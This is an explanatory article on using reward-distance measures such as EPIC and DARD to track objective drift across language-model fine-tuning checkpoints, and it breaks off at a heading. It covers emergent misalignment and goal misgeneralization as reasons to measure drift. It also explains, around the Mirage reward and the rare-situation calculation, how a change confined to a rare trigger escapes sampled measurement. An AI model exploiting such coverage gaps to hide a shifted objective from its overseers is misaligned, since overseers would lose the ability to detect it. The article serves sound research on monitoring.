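# Tracking objective drift across fine-tuning checkpoints with reward distance measures

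## What it means for a model's objective to change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. During fine-tuning, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Later checkpoints usually perform better than earlier ones, and their behaviour may also work towards a different objective. Objective drift is this change in objective, as distinct from any change in skill.

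Reward distances come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize the total score that a rule, called a reward function, gives its behaviour. A reward distance measures how differently two reward functions would direct behaviour, without training a program on either. Researchers could use it to track drift by writing each checkpoint's objective as a reward function, measuring the distance from one checkpoint to the next, and looking for jumps. The hard part is writing the objective as a reward function. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for the successive checkpoints of a language model.

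*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one reason to measure drift: fine-tuning a model only to write insecure code made it broadly misaligned on unrelated questions. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use the term "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" for the more general worry that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. In their own small fine-tuning test, one model drifted little, while misalignment in another rose and then fell, for reasons they could not explain.

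### The stages and the checkpoints they leave

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token, or word fragment, in example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Developers can train a separate reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewards correct answers.

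Each method constrains one quantity and leaves the rest of the model free to change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines an idealised run of each method by that quantity alone. An SFT run is a sequence of checkpoints whose cross-entropy, a measure of how badly they predict the example answers, never rises. An RLVR run is a sequence whose expected reward never falls, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

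Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one example of a checkpoint series. The institute trained the "Think" models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released the checkpoints from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about nine days, compared with about 47 days for everything before them. The team later continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

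The order of stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists another open model, Apertus, which had reinforcement learning before DPO and then a final alignment stage. Checkpoints can also form a tree instead of a line. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3, in which the "Instruct" branch starts from the SFT checkpoint of the "Think" branch and six models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Measuring the distance from the previous checkpoint therefore requires knowing which checkpoint each model was trained from.

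### A robot with a parcel

A toy example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A delivery robot stands in a lobby with a parcel for an office upstairs. It can take the stairs, which lead to a landing, or the lift, which reaches the office half the time and otherwise stops at the landing. From the landing, it can climb the last flight to the office or give up and walk out to the street. The run ends when the robot reaches the office or the street.

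The four places are states, and the things the robot can do in them are actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. Let it pay 10 for any step that ends in the office and 0 for every other step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each later one shrunk by a discount factor γ:

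R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, reaching the office immediately is worth 10, and reaching it one step later is worth 9. The policy "lift, then climb" therefore has an expected return of ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5, the highest of any policy. "Stairs, then climb" has an expected return of 9.

Regret is the return lost under one reward function by following a policy chosen for another. Suppose the robot follows the best policy for a function that rewards only reaching the street. It takes the stairs and quits, which earns nothing under the original reward, so the regret is 9.5. Now suppose the other function still rewards reaching the office but subtracts 2 for each lift ride. Its best policy is "stairs, then climb", and the regret is only 0.5.

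For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

### Why subtracting two rewards misleads

The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to take the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each step. The table gives this distance between the robot's reward and each of four alternatives.

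| | Original | Doubled | Shaped | Redistributed | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, stairs, landing | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobby, lift, office | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobby, lift, landing | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Landing, climb, office | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Landing, quit, street | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| *Return:* lift, then climb | 9.5 | 19 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| *Return:* stairs, then climb | 9 | 18 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
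| *Return:* lift, then quit | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| *Return:* stairs, then quit | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| Straight-line distance from original | 0 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

The doubled, shaped and redistributed rewards all rank the four policies exactly as the original does, while the street reward reverses the ranking. Yet measured by subtraction, the street reward is slightly closer to the original than the shaped reward is. This error can be arbitrarily large. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that εR and −εR order policies in opposite ways however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, the robot's two rewards would be less than 0.3 apart.

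Doubling the reward is harmless because it doubles every return. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The shaped column uses potentials of 2 for the lobby, 10 for the landing and 0 for the places where a run ends. The step from the landing to the office now has a reward of 0, but quitting has a reward of −10, so climbing is still better by the same margin. Over a whole run, each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy starts in the lobby, so every policy's return falls by 2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such shaping preserves the best policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can change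 which policy is best.

Redistribution over next states is one of the exceptions that need an assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) named it and defined it as moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The lift gives a reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for getting stuck, with equal odds, so the average is 5. The redistributed column swaps these two rewards, which leaves the average at 5, so expected returns don't change. The reward of an impossible step, such as stairs leading directly to the office, can take any value.

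This depends on the lift staying broken. If an engineer repairs it so that it always reaches the office, the redistributed reward gives no reward for riding it, and the best policy is to take the stairs. The doubled and shaped rewards still have the same best policy as the original after the repair. When a language model is only writing text, each token leads to one possible next state, so redistribution can change the reward only for steps that cannot happen. The next state depends on chance again when a user replies or a tool returns a result.

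In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Skalse and colleagues base their STARC distances on this result.

### Three steps common to the distances

Training a policy on each reward and comparing what the policies do would avoid this problem, but it is slow. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, that a bad result may come from either the reward or training that failed to optimise it. Reward distances compare the rewards directly, in three steps.

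The first is to canonicalise each reward, which means rewriting it in a standard form so that shaped versions of it become equal. Of the several forms that exist, a convenient one for the robot starts with the worth of each action if the robot tosses a coin at every later choice, then subtracts the average worth of the actions in that state. On the landing, climbing is worth 10 and quitting 0, so the scores are +5 and −5. In the lobby, the lift is worth 7.25 and the stairs 4.5, so the scores are +1.375 and −1.375. The shaped and redistributed rewards give the same four scores, while the doubled reward gives scores twice as large.

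The second step removes scale by dividing each set of scores by its overall size, so the doubled reward now matches the original too.

The third step compares what remains over a coverage distribution, which sets how much each step in the environment counts. A common measure is the Pearson distance, which also removes differences in scale. It is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, and it runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. With equal weight on the robot's four choices, the doubled, shaped and redistributed rewards are all at distance 0 from the original. The street reward is at almost exactly 1. The reward with the lift toll is at about 0.10, which is small, like its regret.

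The choice of coverage distribution can determine the measured distance. Suppose the distribution includes only the two lobby choices. For a robot that chooses by coin toss, the lift is still worth more than the stairs after the toll. A correlation over two points can only be 1 or −1, so here it is 1, and the distance between the toll reward and the original is 0 even though the two rewards have different best policies.

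A distance of this sort is a pseudometric, which means it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and may be zero between two rewards that are not identical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the first of them, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The triangle inequality ensures that the distance from the first checkpoint to the last cannot exceed the sum of the distances between neighbouring checkpoints. Twenty steps that each look negligible can still add up to a large distance, so it makes sense to measure each checkpoint from a fixed early one as well as from the one before.

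### Training signal, competence and objective

The training signal, the model's competence and its objective can all change between two checkpoints, and a test score usually combines their effects. The training signal is what developers optimise the model on at that stage, such as example answers, preference pairs or checked solutions. Competence is how well the model does what it is doing, and the objective is what its behaviour works towards.

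In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its objective was best described as "move right", even though it had been rewarded only for reaching the coin.

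Other agents trained with the coin placed at random in as few as 2% of levels were far more likely to go for it. The reward function was identical in all these runs, so a reward distance applied to the training rewards would have been exactly zero between agents with visibly different objectives. Measuring the distance between the rewards used at each stage of fine-tuning therefore cannot show whether the model's objective changed.

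The distance requires a reward function that describes the checkpoint's own behaviour, but a checkpoint supplies only a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, although many rewards fit the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. Both rankings lead to A, so the difference isn't visible until A becomes unavailable.

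A policy that always takes the best action reveals little about the reward beyond which actions are best. Skalse and colleagues (2022) show that a policy is far more informative if the probability of each action rises with how good the action is. If the probabilities follow a particular exponential rule, with a known parameter β that sets how sharply they rise, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown, the reward's scale can't be determined either, because doubling the reward and halving β gives the same policy.

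Canonicalising and rescaling remove exactly those differences. In this ideal case, a checkpoint that had only become more decisive would be at distance zero from its predecessor, while one whose objective had changed direction would not, which is what a drift measurement should show. This result depends on the exponential rule, which real mistakes need not follow. A robot that cannot find the lift button always takes the stairs, and so does a robot whose reward heavily penalises using the lift. Someone who sees only the policy can therefore mistake a gap in competence for a change of objective.

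Another problem is that these distances were designed to check a learned reward against a known one, and Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Fine-tuning provides no true reward for the model's objective at any stage, so an earlier checkpoint has to serve as the reference model. Both its objective and the later model's must be inferred, for instance from the models' own token probabilities. The distance then measures how much the objective changed, but not whether the original objective was good.

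## EPIC and the reward models saved during training in a maze

The closest published precedent for tracking an objective over checkpoints is a set of curves in the appendix to Gleave and colleagues' paper on EPIC. The researchers trained reward models for an agent in a simulated maze, saved copies during training, and measured how far each copy was from the true reward. As the distance fell, so did the regret of agents trained on those copies. The models were small networks that output a reward, and the researchers knew the true reward, so the experiment avoided the hardest part of the language-model problem. It is still the clearest demonstration of how the measurement works, and the paper also includes a reward designed to defeat the measure.

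### How the canonical form cancels a potential

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It canonicalises a reward R by adding three corrections to it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

A is a random draw from a fixed distribution over actions, S and S′ are independent draws from one fixed distribution over states, and E is the average over these draws. The first correction adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends. The second subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it starts. The third is the same for every step and centres the result, so that after all three corrections the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

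Suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ, and let m be the average of Φ over the state distribution. The table shows how each term changes, first in general and then for the delivery robot's step from the lobby to the landing, with the same potentials and discount factor as before. The four places have equal weight, so m = (2 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.

| Term | Change caused by shaping | Lobby to landing |
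|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | +7.00 |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) | −6.57 |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm | −0.70 |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m | +0.27 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

The sum is zero because S and S′ share a distribution and therefore have the same average potential.

These averages include steps the robot cannot take, such as jumping from the lobby straight to the street. Gleave and colleagues include them because a change in the environment could make them possible. Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward is often inaccurate on steps outside its training data.

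The same aim makes EPIC stricter than the canonical form based on coin tosses. It treats two rewards as equivalent only if scaling and shaping turn one into the other, which guarantees that they share the same best policies however the environment behaves. The robot's redistributed reward is not equivalent to the original by this standard, even though both rank every policy identically while the lift is broken. With equal weight on the five possible steps, its EPIC distance from the original is 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the street reward, which reverses the ranking. The distance of 0.65 reflects a real difference only if an engineer might repair the lift.

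### Reading the number

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of √½, or about 0.71, and a distance well above that means the rewards conflict. In a simulation of a one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of about 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for backflips, and 0.99 between rewards for running forwards and running backwards. Because the formula takes a square root, even a small disagreement produces a noticeable distance, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

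A 3 by 3 gridworld shows that EPIC distance can reveal differences between rewards that behaviour does not. Two of its rewards, Sparse and Dense, look different but are equivalent up to scaling and shaping, so their distance is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, lead to the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, despite its penalty of 1, because the middle row risks a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, but someone who only watched agents in the grid without slipping could conclude that the two objectives were the same.

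EPIC can also be written as half the straight-line distance between the canonical rewards after rescaling each to size one, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this to save money when the true reward is expensive to query. A benchmark's creators can query it a limited number of times and fit a proxy within some distance ε of it. Everyone else then compares new rewards with the proxy, and the distance from the true reward exceeds the measured one by at most ε. In fine-tuning, a reward inferred from the reference model could serve as the proxy, but nobody could measure ε without a true reward to compare it with.

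### The regret bound and its constant

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B when the true reward is A. Gleave and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of reward A over the coverage distribution. The factor of 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The first 2 comes from comparing returns under both rewards, the second from EPIC being half a straight-line distance, and the 4 from canonicalising, which can make a reward up to four times as large.

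K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the two best policies do. K times the coverage probability of any step must be at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. If one of the policies is certain to take a step with a coverage probability of 0.001, K is at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that either policy takes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

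The guarantee is loose even in tiny problems. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 405 for a grid with nine cells and five moves. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 6,480 times ‖R_A‖₂, more than any policy in such a grid could lose. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does, for a given true reward and adequate coverage. Skalse and colleagues later proved that EPIC is not sound, meaning that no fixed multiple of the distance limits regret for every pair of rewards.

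Checking K also requires finding the two best policies, which takes the training that EPIC was meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, since including impossible ones only raises K. In continuous tasks such as the maze, the best policy may follow a single line to which the coverage distribution gives zero probability. For such tasks, they assume that rewards change smoothly from place to place and replace K with a measure of the distance between the policy's distribution and the coverage distribution.

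There is no bound in the opposite direction. If the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of the agent's action, every policy earns the same return and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. A large distance therefore does not prove that behaviour will change.

### Samples and running times

Outside small grids, EPIC must be estimated from samples. The main experiments used 32,768 steps from the coverage distribution and another 32,768 draws for the averages in the canonical form, and repeated the estimate with 30 random seeds. Pairing every step with every draw takes about 1.07 billion reward evaluations.

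Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five handwritten rewards for PointMass, a task in which an agent moves along a line towards its centre. The full estimate took just under two hours. A coarse estimate, with 4,096 samples per batch and three seeds, took 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the rewards instead would have taken about four hours.

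"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares EPIC with two baselines it introduces, NPEC and ERC. NPEC uses gradient descent to search for the version of one reward that is closest to the other. The main text gives its running time as 31 hours, but the appendix lists 29,769 seconds, or about eight hours. ERC correlates the total returns of whole episodes and took 23 minutes. Neither baseline was reliable. For pairs of rewards that differ only by shaping, EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while NPEC's was as high as 0.58 and ERC's as high as 0.56.

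EPIC's noise floor is therefore very low when the rewards are simple formulas that take almost no compute to evaluate. If each evaluation needed a pass through a large language model, even the coarse estimate would require about 17 million passes.

### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

In PointMaze, the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The maze has two versions with the wall in different places, and an agent that has learned the first runs into the wall in the second. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models in the first version, using data generated from the true reward. The regression model learned from reward labels, and the preference model from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy, called the generator, to imitate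 them. One AIRL model scores only states, and the other both states and actions.

The team measured each model's distance from the true reward over three coverage distributions. The first came from an agent acting at random, the second from an expert, and the third from a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 0.05 at each step. They also trained new agents on each reward, with nine seeds, and recorded their returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. The last row is Mirage, a misleading reward that the team wrote by hand.

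| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
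| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, a low distance went with good returns in both mazes, and all three coverage distributions ranked the models in the same order. The two good models had distances of 0.1 or below, and the two bad ones had distances of 0.4 or above. These results show that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but with no models in between, they give little evidence about whether a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is a concern.

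The returns are also a noisy standard. In the second maze, agents trained on the preference model earned higher returns than agents trained on the true reward, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

The AIRL results matter most for objective drift because only these two models inferred their reward from behaviour, which anyone studying a language-model checkpoint would also have to do. Their generators performed well in the first maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained on the inferred rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps the generators took and wrong elsewhere. So a policy can be nearly as good as an expert while the reward inferred with it is far from the true one. If the same happened with two language-model checkpoints, a large distance between their inferred rewards could come entirely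 from the inference, even if the objective had not changed between them.

### Distance and regret during training

The appendix repeats this comparison for reward models saved during training. Each of the four models has its own panel, which plots results against training progress from 0 to 100%. Three lines show the EPIC, NPEC and ERC distances from the true reward, using the mixture coverage. Two more show regret in the first and second maze, which the team measured by training an agent on each saved copy.

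The lines stay close together throughout. The regression and preference models soon reach low distance and regret, while the AIRL models take longer and fluctuate more. Gleave and colleagues describe distance and regret as highly correlated but give no coefficient, and each point comes from a single seed.

The experiment tracked a reward model, which returns a number for any step it is given, and compared it with a known true reward. A language-model checkpoint is a policy with no stated reward, and the experiment did not track policies of that kind. Even its good policies, the AIRL generators, appear in the curves only through the rewards inferred alongside them.

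The curves also show each checkpoint's distance from the true reward, not from the previous checkpoint. By the triangle inequality, if one checkpoint is 0.5 from the true reward and the next is 0.1 from it, the two are between 0.4 and 0.6 apart. If both are 0.3 from it, they could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 apart, so a flat curve doesn't show that the reward has stopped changing.

Later work still relies on a known reward. Vision-language models can act as reward models by scoring how well an image matches a written goal. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, measured EPIC distance before and after fine-tuning such a model on four control tasks. The distance from the true reward fell in all four. The largest drop was from 0.43 to 0.28, for balancing a pole, while the distance for a reaching robot arm fell from 0.34 to 0.31.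 They used the true reward to measure the distance but not to fine-tune the model.

Human labels can sometimes stand in for the true reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulated humanoid to kneel or do the splits, tasks with no reward function. They had a person mark which states met the goal, then computed the EPIC distance between the reward model and those yes-or-no labels. The distance correlated well with the performance of agents trained on the reward model. This works for a pose recognisable in a picture, but the equivalent label for a language model's overall objective is less clear.

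*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on the maze curves. It compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on the results. Over five rounds, the study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was between about 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and it rose slightly over the rounds. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four locomotion and control tasks.

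The two results are compatible. The maze models started far from the true reward and were trained on data generated from it, so both distance and regret could fall a lot. The rewards written by language models were mostly much closer to the true reward than chance from the first round, which left less room for the distance to fall. The main exception fits this explanation, since one system's first rewards for two of the locomotion and control tasks were near chance, and its average distance did fall. EPIC also ignores shaping, which can greatly affect how much a policy learns in limited training. The coverage came only from policies that were already competent, so the distance could miss differences between rewards in situations an agent encounters while it is still failing. For drift tracking, this suggests that small changes in the distance may mean little for measured performance.

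### Mirage and rare situations

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to exploit gaps in coverage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage scores about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL model.

Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot, so over random coverage Mirage's distance from the true reward is only 0.017, which makes it look better than the regression model at 0.036. The expert almost never goes there either, and over expert coverage the distance is 0.00005, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. The problem shows up only over the mixture, where the distance is 0.397, because the expert moves often take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal.

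This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because an agent trained on Mirage goes to a spot that the expert coverage distribution gives almost no probability, which makes K enormous.

Broader coverage does not always help. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately odd distributions, and Mirage's distance was at most 0.042 under all of them. One drew positions and velocities independently at random, which produced physically impossible steps and gave distances of 0.00006 for Mirage and 0.398 for the good regression model. Another confined the agent to a tiny square away from the goal, where the regression model's distance was 0.705, as if it were unrelated to the true reward. Their slides give the rule that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. Mirage under the impossible steps is an exception, because the very broad coverage still missed the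 one place that mattered and so overestimated Mirage's similarity to the true reward.

A wide confidence interval can be a warning sign. Over random coverage, the 95% interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, evidently because a few rare samples had a large effect, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. There was no such warning with expert coverage, because Mirage's interval was about as narrow as the true reward's.

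A rough calculation shows how little a rare difference affects the distance. Suppose two canonical rewards agree except on a fraction p of the coverage, where one is higher by M standard deviations, and that this difference is unrelated to the rest of the reward. Their correlation is then about 1/√(1 + M²p), and the distance is about M√p/2 when M²p is small. For a very large difference of M = 10, the distance is 0.38 if the rewards differ on 1% of the coverage, 0.05 if they differ on one step in 10,000, and 0.005 if they differ on one in a million.

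Fine-tuning could change a language model's objective in just one rare situation, such as when a particular phrase appears or when the model has access to a payment system. If that situation made up one step in a million, a sample of 32,768 steps would usually not include it, and the estimated distance would be zero however much the objective had changed there. Raising the situation's share of the sample to 1% would make the change obvious, but the people choosing the sample would have to think of including it.

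## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards on steps that can occur

EPIC's canonical form includes steps that cannot occur. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model is trained only on steps that really happened, so it could return almost any value for a step like this, and EPIC would average many such values into every canonical reward.

Rewards learned from two language-model checkpoints could agree on everything the models can do and still be far apart by EPIC, because they differ on steps that never occur. Two later distances are designed to prevent this. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), by Wulfe and colleagues, takes its next states from a model of the environment, while the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes them from recorded steps.

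### Next states from a transition model

DARD canonicalises the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, as in EPIC. EPIC also uses random states for S′ and S″, but DARD draws them from a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The DARD distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonical forms.

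Shaping still cancels. The second term removes the potential of s′ but adds that of S″, and the third removes the potential of s but adds that of S′. The last term removes both added potentials, which requires it to combine the same S′ and S″. Since S″ follows s′ and not S′, the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible.

One example is the delivery robot's step up the stairs from the lobby to the landing. If the robot chooses its action in the lobby by coin toss, it reaches the landing with probability 3/4 and the office with probability 1/4, so S′ is the landing or the office. A coin toss on the landing leads to the office or the street, so S″ is the office or the street. The first three terms use only steps the robot can take, but a quarter of the weight in the last term falls on steps out of the office, where the run has already ended.

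Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such steps are close to possible ones. That is plausible for a moving ball or a robot arm, which cannot get far in two steps, but less so for text. If the text so far is "The cat" and the next token is "sat", S′ might be "The cat ran" and S″ "The cat sat down". No token turns one into the other, and the same is true of nearly every pair in the last term. A reward that depends only on the text and the chosen token can still be evaluated on these pairs, because it ignores the next state, but then the potentials no longer match and some shaping remains. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

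### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward, using steps from either random or expert behaviour. They then trained agents on each reward and recorded their return under the true one. All figures are averages over five runs.

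The handwritten "feasible" reward equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. The regression model learned from steps labeled with their shaped reward. The "shuffled" model learned the same way, but from steps with randomly swapped next states, the kind EPIC averages over. The preference model learned from comparisons, as in the maze experiments.

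| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bouncing Balls* | | | | | |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Feasible | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 0.601 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 11.9 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 12.0 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 10.8 |
| *Reacher* | | | | | |
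| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Feasible | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | 0.221 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on the regression model's rewards performed well, and the model's DARD distance over random coverage was 0.028. Its EPIC distance was 0.690, about the distance expected between two unrelated rewards. The EPIC distance was high because the model had not learned from impossible steps. The shuffled model, which had the same labels but also learned from such steps, had an EPIC distance of only 0.014.

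In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference model closer to the true reward than the regression model, although agents earned 32.8 when trained on the preference model and 82.3 when trained on the regression model. The two EPIC distances differed by 0.017 with random coverage and 0.005 with expert coverage. Both differences are within about 1.5 standard errors of zero, so the safer conclusion is that EPIC did not distinguish the good reward from the bad one. DARD did, by a small margin, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064 and standard errors of about 0.002.

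A DARD value means little by itself because it depends on the coverage. With expert coverage, the good regression model was 0.184 from the true reward, nearly three times as far as the bad preference model was with random coverage. Anyone tracking a series of checkpoints would have to keep the coverage fixed.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC, but the evidence comes from favourable settings. Wulfe and colleagues lengthened Reacher's time step and added a bonus for reaching the target so that neighbouring steps would have clearly different rewards. They also generated 128 rewards for the arm by weighting three components at random. A low DARD distance generally went with a high return, but much depended on the weight for reaching the target. When that weight made reaching the target a penalty, agents learned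 to stay away from it.

The transition model can also introduce error. The DARD figures above for Bouncing Balls used an approximate model that assumed every ball keeps a constant velocity. Replacing it with a trained network barely changed the distances. The figures for the arm used the exact simulator, and replacing that with a trained network lowered the regression model's distance from 0.184 to 0.143 with expert coverage. The network overestimated how far the arm moves, so it produced fewer of the borderline cases in which the rewards disagreed. Similarly, a driving model trained on data with few collisions may never predict one. DARD could then treat two rewards that differ only over collisions as equivalent, unless the coverage includes collisions.

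Wulfe and colleagues also propose a use close to tracking drift. When engineers retrain a deployed system's reward function on new data, they could use the old version's validation data to measure the distance between the two versions. A small distance would support deploying the new version, and a large one would be a reason to inspect the cases where the two differ. Wulfe and colleagues do not test this procedure, and the old validation data may not include the situations in which the new reward differs.

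### Noise between neighbouring steps

DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby steps from each step's own reward. Where nearby steps have almost the same reward, this leaves little except the reward model's errors. Suppose the true reward varies with a standard deviation of 1 across an environment but only 0.01 between neighbouring steps, and the model's random errors are also about 0.01. Comparing rewards across the whole environment gives a distance of about 0.005, but comparing only the local differences gives about 0.38, because the errors are as large as the differences themselves.

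Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the PointMaze task from the EPIC experiments. For a regression model, the DARD distance was 0.195 with random coverage and 0.480 with expert coverage, while the EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times longer, so that one move changed the reward more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. The task also suits EPIC because its true reward does not depend on the next state, and reward models trained on it tend to ignore the next state too. Impossible next states therefore have little effect on the EPIC distances.

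### The three-state cycle

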